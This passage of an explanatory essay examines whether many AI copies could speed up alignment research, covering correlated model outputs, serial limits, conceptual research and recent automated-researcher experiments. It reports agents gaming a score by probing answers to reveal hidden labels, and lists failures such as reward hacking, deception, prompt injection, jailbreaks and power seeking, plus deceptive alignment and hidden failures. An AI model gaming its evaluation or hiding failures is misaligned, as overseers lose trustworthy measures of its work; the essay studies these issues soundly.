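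Changing the instructions seems more promising for producing ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their requests for metaphors, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the answers they could classify to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch (2024) had more success with product ideas when they told GPT-4 to work through the task in steps. Its ideas became nearly as varied as those from groups of people.

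When the task was judging, Kohli found that the same technique, asking models to reason step by step, raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Rewording the question made almost no difference. Instructions can make copies search in different places, but they may not change how the copies judge the results.

Using several models helps somewhat. In Davey and colleagues' data, switching models gave more variety than asking one model again, but less than asking different people. Kohli got no benefit from choosing judges by company. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies lowered the effective number to 1.9, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies.

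Giving copies different information may matter more. Human scientists differ partly because they have read different papers and seen different experiments fail, and a developer can give copies different papers and results to read. In *Nova* (2024), Xiang Hu and others had a model plan what to look up, read new papers and then revise its ideas over several rounds. The system produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as it did without these steps. A later section describes Anthropic's experiments with teams of automated researchers, which are relevant to how well copies can divide their work.

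The most thorough remedy is to train the models differently. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. In every pair, the base model continued Reddit conversations in more varied ways. Much of the sameness may therefore come from the later training, which costs far less to repeat than the first stage. A developer could make several research models from one base model by rewarding different approaches. They would still share whatever blind spots the base model had, and nobody has shown that such models find different scientific concepts.

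### Human scientists are similar too

Human scientists are not fully independent of one another either, because they learn from the same textbooks, cite the same canon and often train in the same few laboratories. If the errors of a thousand scientists have a correlation of 0.1, pooling their judgments is only about as accurate as pooling those of ten independent scientists.

In Kohli's data, ten people doing the same sentence task were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of questions. This implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, so no number of people would be equivalent to more than about 6 to 12 independent judges. The limit for the models is about 3. The limit for people is therefore perhaps two to four times as high, which is a large advantage but far smaller than the difference between a thousand researchers and one.

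Even this comparison favours people. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so a misreading shared by most people counts as correct, while one shared by the models counts as an error. The people were also strangers who labelled sentences without being able to confer. Scientists talk to each other, read the same reviews and compete for the same grants, so their judgments may be more alike.

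Human science gets some of its variety from the separation between groups of researchers. Persi Diaconis, for example, got help from a Soviet visitor that his American colleagues had been unable to give, and more Americans with the same training might not have made a difference. A developer running many copies of one model would have to create such separation on purpose.

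## Work that more researchers can shorten and work they cannot

Researchers can divide parallel work and do it at the same time. In serial work, each step depends on the last, so a thousand researchers may be no faster than a few, even if they have different training and ideas. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has argued that AI alignment needs a lot of serial work, so recruiting more researchers will not speed it up much.

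### A project that takes at least 25 years

In 2022 Soares illustrated his argument with invented numbers, supposing that aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

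The project therefore cannot take less than 25 years, however many people work on it. Ten people would need 100 years, 20 would need 50, and 40 would need 25. With 40 people, four can work on the long pieces at the same time while the other 36 each do five of the 180 short pieces.

Soares criticised researchers who defend work that advances AI on the grounds that it advances alignment even more. If human-level AI is 26 years away and their work brings it two years closer, nobody can finish the long pieces in time, even if the same work completes all 900 years of the parallel research.

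Computer scientists call a similar limit Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work goes S times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ S)

If 40 percent of the work goes 90 times as fast, the whole goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Even if that part took no time, the whole would go only 1.67 times as fast. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic, partly because it assumes that the bottlenecks stay the same.

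A serial limit is more severe than the duplication penalty. Even with a λ of 0.4, a million times as many researchers work about 250 times as fast, so a large enough workforce can reach any speed. But if one person has to do a tenth of the work in sequence, no workforce can be more than ten times as fast as that person working alone.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) criticises standard growth models for leaving out the limit on how much extra researchers can speed up work. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Economists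 have checked these models against growth of a few percent a year, but taken literally, the models imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in a finite time.

λ may also fall as a workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might do the most parallelizable tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder to divide. In Soares's example, λ is 1 up to 40 people and zero after that.

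### Einstein, Grothendieck and new generations

Soares thinks people can do some alignment research in parallel, such as observing how AI systems behave. Based on the history of mathematics and physics, he expects the search for the right concepts to be the part that has to be done in sequence. He doubts that general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, could have come about without one researcher spending years rethinking the basic ideas.

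He also believes that technical fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation then replaces those concepts, having learned enough from the existing work to understand the problem while still being young enough to see it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, however many people join. He considers even 25 years fast for such a change.

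Einstein took eight years to develop general relativity, from his first idea about gravity in 1907 to the final equations in 1915. In 1912 the mathematician Marcel Grossmann directed him to geometry that Riemann had begun in the 1850s. Grothendieck wrote his main treatise with Jean Dieudonné and tested his ideas in a large seminar. Critics of Soares have pointed out that Einstein and Grothendieck both gained a great deal from collaborators. But a hundred more collaborators like Grossmann would probably not have produced general relativity much sooner, because Einstein needed only one person to tell him about the geometry.

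Quantum mechanics is a better example of a generational delay. Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg, who was born the following year, published the first version of the modern theory in 1925. Soares cites Planck's remark about scientists dying out, which has only weak support as a general rule. But Soares's argument requires only that younger people are more likely to find a new concept, not that older ones refuse to accept it. The 25-year delay may also have had other causes, including the First World War, slow experiments and the small number of physicists.

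### Researchers who each start something new

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, nearly every newcomer able to lead research starts a new direction. He thought, for example, that the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known figures, did nothing to speed each other up. He estimated that colleagues and support staff could make a lead researcher about twice as fast. He had tried and failed to get several leaders to share one direction.

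Soares considers this healthy for a young field, but he worries about what it means for how long alignment will take. If every direction would take 30 years of study to succeed, starting more of them would not make success come sooner.

That conclusion depends on every direction taking the same time. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, worked out what happens when the times vary. They studied computer programs that search partly at random, and ran many copies of a program until one found a solution. Suppose each search takes a fixed time x₀ plus an exponential wait that averages w. An exponential wait is one in which the chance of success in the next moment is always the same, however long the search has already lasted. The first of n independent searches then finishes after an average of

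x₀ + w ÷ n

Their predictions matched real runs very well with up to 100 processors and were off by about 20 percent with up to 256.

The table applies this reasoning to research. In every row a single direction takes 30 years on average, and the directions are independent.

| Time that one direction takes | First of 10 finishes | First of 1,000 finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
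| Ten steps in sequence, each an exponential wait averaging 3 years | 17 years | 8 years |
| 15 fixed years plus an exponential wait averaging 15 | 16.5 years | 15 years |
| Anything from 10 to 50 years, all equally likely | 13.6 years | 10 years |
| An exponential wait averaging 30 years | 3 years | 11 days |

If waiting times are purely exponential, no time is lost because progress in separate directions doesn't combine. Ten people who pursue ten directions finish, on average, as quickly as ten people who divide one direction perfectly among themselves. If 15 years of the work are fixed, however, adding directions can at most halve the time.

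Purely exponential waits are implausible for conceptual research, because they imply that someone is as likely to succeed in the first week as in any week ten years later. People need time to learn a subject and find out what is wrong with it. But a fixed wait of exactly 30 years for every direction is just as implausible. The truth is probably in between, with additional directions helping but with sharply diminishing returns. Some of the fixed time may also have passed already, since people have worked on a few directions in alignment for many years.

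In the row with ten stacked steps, no step has a minimum length, but a researcher working alone would have to be lucky on many of them to finish early. If ten people work on the same ten steps, and all move on as soon as one person completes a step, each step takes 0.3 years on average and all ten take three years instead of 17. The gain comes entirely from using one another's intermediate results, which researchers working in unrelated directions cannot easily do.

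### Short paths and dead ends

Several people replied to Soares that some research directions probably take much less time than others, so exploring many is a good way to find a short one. This is true in every row of the table except the top one, though a fixed minimum time limits the gain.

Another reply was that most directions probably lead nowhere. If each direction has a one in ten chance of working and takes ten years, trying ten at once gives a 65 percent chance of success after ten years, and trying fifty gives more than 99 percent. More researchers make success more likely, but not earlier. Someone who doubts that alignment will succeed at all could value that more than saving a few years.

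Failed directions can also help people who start later. A newcomer can learn in a few days why an approach failed, though finding out may have taken years. Soares partly agrees, since he thinks perhaps only people who grew up with earlier failures can see the right direction. But this also makes the work partly serial, because a second generation cannot learn from failures that have not happened yet. A larger first generation would find more dead ends, but its successors would still need time to learn from them.

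It is also hard to tell in advance which work is serial. One critic noted that Soares's advice to protect serial research assumes that somebody can recognise it, and that parallel research may be what reveals which steps matter.

### Evidence from past discoveries

Historical cases could help determine which row of the table is most realistic. A researcher could choose problems that scientists stated clearly at a known date and list every serious attempt to solve them, including the failures. If the chance of success in a given year did not depend on how long someone had already worked, the waits would be roughly exponential. If almost nobody succeeded in the first ten years, there would be a long fixed period. One participant in the debate asked historians for a similar study, but the arguments so far rest on a few examples.

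Two mathematicians independently proved the prime number theorem in 1896, 37 years after Riemann outlined a plan for the proof. If each had faced an independent, exponentially distributed wait averaging decades, the second proof would typically have come decades after the first. Both probably had to wait for the same groundwork, so a hundred more people attempting the final step in 1870 would have achieved little. However, simultaneous discoveries like this may not be typical, since historians remember them because they are striking.

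Engineering projects seem easier to divide among many people. One critic pointed to how quickly technology advances in wartime, when governments put large teams on a problem, but the usual examples are successes. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s also had plenty of money and talented people, and it fell short of its organisers' hopes. Soares's colleagues accept that many engineers could help with alignment once someone works out what to build.

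### Faster researchers and more researchers

With AI, a developer could make researchers faster as well as more numerous. Soares's project would still take 25 years with forty million researchers working at ordinary human speed, but forty researchers who thought 15 times as fast as people, and never had to wait for anything, would finish it in 20 months.

The factor of 15 comes from a 2023 estimate for a hypothetical language model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips. Those chips could then run enough copies of the model to write 20 million tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about 50 per copy. The estimate assumes that 100 tokens are worth one second of a human researcher's work, and that ten copies can split them. Ten copies writing ten tokens each take a fifth of a second, so together they work five times as fast as one person. They also work 24 hours a day instead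 of eight, which makes them 15 times as fast overall.

The estimate is 15,000 such researchers, but its assumptions imply about 40,000. The lower figure omits the longer working day from their total output. The assumed number of tokens per second of research matters far more, and the estimate's author admits to more or less making it up. If one second of research needed a chain of 100 tokens instead of ten, each group would be only 1.5 times as fast as a person, and 25 years of serial thinking would take almost 17 years.

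More recent estimates give larger numbers of researchers. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* put the company's capacity at about 7 million human-equivalent workers on tasks its models could do, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. Chan and colleagues (2026) put it at about 20 million top researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

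These totals do not separate the number of copies from their speed, and Epoch AI notes that it ignored how fast the systems run. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one day of a researcher's work. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second would produce that in less than three hours, so it would do nearly nine days' work every 24 hours. The 20 million researchers would then be about 2.3 million copies, and 25 years of serial thinking would take about three years. But Chan and colleagues also allow for a day's work being anything from 50,000 to 5 million tokens. Across that range, the same 25 years of thinking would take between three and a half months and 29 years at the same writing speed.

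AI might also shorten the delay between generations of researchers. A developer can train a new model in months and give it the existing literature, without waiting for students to grow up. But the new model might not see the problem differently, since models tend to give similar answers. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says today's AI teams are much less varied.

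### Experiments and coordination

Faster thinking does not shorten an experiment that takes a fixed time. Suppose one of Soares's 25-year pieces consists of 20 years of thinking and five years of waiting for results. Researchers who think 15 times as fast would finish the thinking in about 16 months, but the whole piece would still take more than six years. If each training run depends on the result of the last, five years is only enough time for 20 runs of three months. Chan and colleagues say runs can currently take three months or more. They suggest that researchers might avoid some of the wait by improving a model after its main training or by finding more efficient ways to train, but say it is unclear how far this could go.

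Trammell points out that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once but does not shorten any one of them. Shortening them takes better technology, such as faster chips. The fixed time could therefore fall as technology improves, but a developer could not reduce it just by adding more copies.

He also expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, share code and results directly, and begin work without years of training. This could greatly increase the number that can usefully work together, but he thinks there would still be a limit at any given time. Someone has to divide the work, avoid repetition and combine the results, and finding better ways to do this also takes research.

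If those methods improve as quickly as the AI workforce grows, Trammell finds that progress accelerates as standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would show when additional agents begin to repeat work or get in each other's way. It would be a much better test of λ for sudden expansions than the historical record, though we would learn little from it about conceptual research, where results are harder to score.

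The advantage of speed also depends on how much calendar time is left. AI that speeds up alignment research would probably speed up the development of more capable AI at about the same time. The 2023 estimate is therefore for a cautious group of developers who are ahead of their rivals, stop advancing their systems, and use their lead for alignment research. Each month of lead would give them 15 months of serial thinking, so they would need a lead of 20 months to fit in 25 years of it, and a longer one if they had to wait for experiments.

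## Conceptual alignment research and automated researchers

A long lead over rivals would help cautious developers only if their AI systems could do the thinking that alignment requires. Some of that thinking is conceptual and involves working out what to measure or build before anyone can run a useful experiment.

Researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. Before they can test for it, they have to define it precisely enough to distinguish it from ordinary mistakes. Researchers also study a chatbot's persona, the character it seems to have. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, lists as an open question whether a persona is a hidden factor behind many answers, a cluster of internal states, or a pattern the model tends to return to. Other conceptual work proposes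 methods. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and others suggested that two AI systems could debate a question while a person judges, in the hope that false claims would be harder to defend than to expose. They had to support the proposal mostly by argument, because no language model at the time could hold such a debate.

Africa, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, believes that alignment research is held back mainly by a shortage of precise questions and good strategic judgment. Three of his team's five research agendas say explicitly that the team has not found the right questions. He wrote in March 2026 that AI might make people about twice as productive at this work by suggesting ideas, but expected no larger change within 18 months.

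Few people work on any of this. According to a 2025 count, the equivalent of about 600 full-time researchers worked in technical AI safety, which includes alignment, and 500 people did related work such as policy. The technical figure had doubled since 2022, whereas the world's scientific workforce takes about 21 years to double. The count leaves out people who split their time between safety and other AI research, and it may already be too low, because training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026. Nobody has counted conceptual researchers separately. If they are a tenth of the 600, there are about 60 in the world, and each additional one could make a real difference.

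### Research that people can check only by thinking

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls research conceptual when experiments and mathematics can't help much in checking it, so people have to think about it and argue. His main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where disagreements can last for generations. He contrasts conceptual research with work that people can check by looking at a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text, and with most sciences, where people rely on experiments and mathematics and have a strong record of telling good work from bad.

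General relativity does not count as conceptual research under this definition, because mathematicians could check its equations and astronomers could compare its predictions with the orbit of Mercury. The definition therefore excludes many of the most famous conceptual breakthroughs in science. It depends only on how hard it is to tell whether an idea is right, not on how hard the idea is to think of.

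Conceptual research can also become empirical. Deceptive alignment was largely a theoretical worry when Evan Hubinger and others analysed it in 2019, but researchers have since produced related behaviour in real models. Carlsmith's concern is whether an idea can be tested by the time people have to decide whether to rely on it.

One critic thought it would be simpler to place ideas on a range from easy to hard to check. The critic thought that a few scientists with good judgment often recognise a correct idea from indirect evidence, and later experiments persuade everyone else, but that philosophers have no comparable way to settle an argument, so bad ideas can survive and the people who hold them can hire others. If this is right, alignment may lack a reliable way to recognise good concepts even after someone has found them.

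### Whether experimental work can come first

Carlsmith expects that aligning a superintelligence will require conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic that developers can build the first trustworthy automated researchers, as good as the best human ones, without major advances that experiments cannot check. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, whose builders wouldn't necessarily need to do much physics themselves.

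His plan begins with experimental alignment research, which he thinks people can judge about as well as they judge biology. This research also has practical advantages over biology, since researchers can inspect a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. Automated researchers would do much of the work, a lot of which would test ways to supervise AI on questions that people cannot easily judge.

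Physicists from other specialities could try to reproduce a recent result in string theory with help from a model that has not seen it, using a method such as debate to check the model's claims. String theorists could then judge whether the attempt succeeded. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. A method that passed many such tests would deserve some trust on questions whose answers nobody knows.

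The difficulty is moving from questions with known answers to questions without them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can directly measure how well a model performs on a task that people cannot judge. A developer would have to predict this from easier tasks, and the prediction might fail on the questions that matter. Carlsmith acknowledges that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose judgment an automated researcher should match.

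The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that ordinary science already depends on conceptual thinking. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling molecules, and found figures of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Someone who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers and conclude that biology is messy. Wentworth's explanation was that the researchers in one of the experiments had unknowingly measured something else, perhaps how quickly the molecules leave the gap between cells.

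Carlsmith agreed that noticing this takes conceptual thinking, but replied that biologists could test the explanation once somebody had suggested it. A developer could therefore reward an AI for suggestions that pass such tests. Wentworth answered that it is much harder to check whether an AI has left something out. A researcher can usually check an AI's report that an analysis is missing an important idea, but nobody can confirm a report that nothing is missing.

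This objection is especially serious for new concepts. In 1900 no reviewer could have pointed out that the standard account of Mercury's orbit lacked the curvature of space and time, because nobody had thought of it. Astronomers at least knew that the orbit did not match the theory. An alignment plan could have an equally large gap with no failed prediction to reveal it. Tests like the one with string theory would help a little, since researchers could check whether an AI notices that a known idea is missing. But such tests can only use ideas that people have already found.

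Carlsmith said that other fields have the same problem. For example, nobody can confirm that an AI has not overlooked a better design for language models, and companies have strong commercial reasons to get better at eliciting such ideas from their systems. This is a good answer to the claim that alignment is harder to automate than other research, but it is less reassuring about safety. As Carlsmith notes, a company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after a serious error in the argument that a system is safe.

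Others think alignment needs few new concepts. Africa describes the view that alignment problems will remain easy to find and solve, even if developers find them late. He also reports that some optimists do not expect AI to take over conceptual and strategic judgment, because they think this judgment is unnecessary.

Current systems give this view some support. They often misbehave openly or reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, so developers can find a failure, train the model not to repeat it, and check whether the training worked. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers may be able to continue this way without a new theory. But this depends on failures staying visible, and a more capable system might hide them. Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods tested only on systems weaker than humans may not work on stronger ones.

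### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Recent experiments show that AI can already do some alignment research very well when it has a score to improve. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), describe one such experiment at Anthropic, on a problem that imitates people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels data, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is to make the strong model perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is

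gap recovered = (result of the method − result of the weak model) ÷ (result with correct labels − result of the weak model)

If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time after training on correct labels, a method that reaches 75 percent scores 0.75, because it recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between them.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task that involved predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing results through a forum, and scored 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

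The comparison gave the agents several advantages. If the two people worked eight hours a day, the agents had about seven times as many hours. The agents could also invent new methods, while the people adjusted old ones. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt to the test. Some agents cheated by changing one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat.

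Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Wen and colleagues tried two methods on mathematics and programming. The best one worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and saw no clear improvement, though they suspect they had not found the best way to use it.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the agents benefited from different starting points. They gave each agent in one team of nine its own loosely worded direction, and gave a second team of nine no directions. The team with directions improved faster and reached a higher final score. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers. This supports the idea that a developer can get more from many copies by deliberately giving them different directions.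 But the experiment compared only one team of each kind, so part of the difference could be due to chance. Both teams were the same size, so the experiment also cannot show how much a larger team would add.

In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a long list of specific ideas before any experiments began. This worked much worse than vague directions. The ideas again clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded well founded did not work. In conceptual research, people could not run an experiment to find out which of the good-sounding ideas were wrong.

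*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger study, which covers ten common failures of AI systems. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models, with about 30 minutes of training for each attempt. The table gives Chen and colleagues' figures for how far the agents' best method moved a model from its original score towards a perfect one.

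| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Gives answers under pressure that contradict its own information | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or web page | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | 60% |
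| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it should express doubt | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each figure combines three to five tests, and a method scores zero unless it improves every one. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

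Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss fairly large losses. The best methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the check because the samples were too small to rule out chance.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. They collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved results on every test and preserved the model's general abilities.

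However, each person submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each one. The best of 150 attempts would look good partly by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The experiment does show that AI can search cheaply when each attempt takes half an hour and gets an immediate score. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

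Chen and colleagues compared 30 agent runs that began with a researcher's idea to 30 that did not, and both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents different human ideas did not help either. This differs from what Wen and colleagues found, perhaps because the ten failures in Chen and colleagues' study already have well-known remedies. On sycophancy, for example, 98 percent of the agents' methods used one approach from the literature. Agents lose little by converging on an approach that works, but nobody knows the right approach to an unsolved conceptual problem.

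Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best raised the early version's score on simulated conversations to 65 percent. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This is probably the best evidence for the view that each generation of AI will align the next without new concepts. But the score covers only the same ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

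### Research questions without a score

Agents have done much worse on open questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of chatbot personas, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for running the model and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

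The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty software and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help, although nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the finished papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Single reviews at such conferences are unreliable, but these scores came with detailed reasons from people who had spent months on the same questions.

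According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents began with sensible ideas similar to those of the human authors, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would help, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents usually added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of changing the research. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

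The failures are similar to the ones Wentworth worries about. The agents could make measurements, but they were bad at deciding what a measurement meant and what would settle the question. Both research questions could be tested by experiment, so they would not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, but his plan needs automated researchers who can do experimental research well. However, the human experts easily recognised that the papers were poor, which supports his view that people can judge experimental research and could use those judgments to improve the agents.

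Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach, and one of them, Africa, had already argued that AI lacked this kind of judgment. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the result may soon be out of date.

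The researchers in all these experiments could reliably tell success from failure. Wen and colleagues had correct labels, Chen and colleagues had tests, and Kirgis and colleagues had experts who had already worked on the questions. An unsolved conceptual problem has no correct labels, and no expert has solved it. Success on the scored tasks is therefore weak evidence that the agents could do conceptual research. Their failure on the open questions suggests that conceptual research would be at least as difficult for them.

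### More research than people can check

Even good automated researchers could produce more work than people can judge. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because an expert needed days to grade each one. If all 600 technical safety researchers did nothing but review papers, at two days per paper, they could review 1,500 in a five-day week. A workforce of 150,000 AI researchers, each writing one paper a week, would produce a hundred times as many.

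Human judgment would then limit the pace of research, as would any step that AI does not speed up (Amdahl's law). Wen and colleagues found that checking the methods in their experiment was much quicker than inventing them. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that work but that people cannot understand.

Reviewers could go faster by checking less carefully. Suppose 5 percent of papers contain a serious error, and careful reviewers catch 90 percent of them. Of 1,500 papers, 75 have a serious error, and seven or eight of those get through. If the same reviewers hurry through 15,000 papers and catch only half of the errors, 375 flawed papers get through.

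Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be unusually hard to catch. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, which reviewers have not learned to look for. Many papers can share one mistake, such as a wrong theory of how models behave, so ten studies suggesting that a new system is safe may be much weaker evidence than they seem.

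Science usually corrects such mistakes eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and physicists gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers may not have that long, because if they wrongly judge a system safe, a developer could release it before anyone discovers the error.

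AI reviewers could relieve some of the pressure. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints. Both papers were bad, so we can't tell from the experiment whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one. AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the models that wrote the papers, since different models often make the same mistakes.

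Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. Researchers could test the condensed version by seeing how well another agent can use it to predict the conclusions of the full body of work. People could also judge the automated researcher instead of each result, as readers trust a textbook partly because they trust its authors. Carlsmith thinks studies of how AI systems behave and what happens inside them could justify such trust, provided the systems are not deliberately hiding something.

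Suppose automated researchers propose 10,000 new concepts for alignment, and ten of them are right. Reviewers who accept 90 percent of the good proposals and 5 percent of the bad ones would end up with nine good ones and about 500 bad ones. Physicists in this position could test all of them by experiment. Alignment researchers might have to reread them and argue, and proposals that convinced them the first time could easily convince them again. Running ten times as many AI researchers would produce more good concepts, but also ten times as many convincing bad ones for people to rule out.
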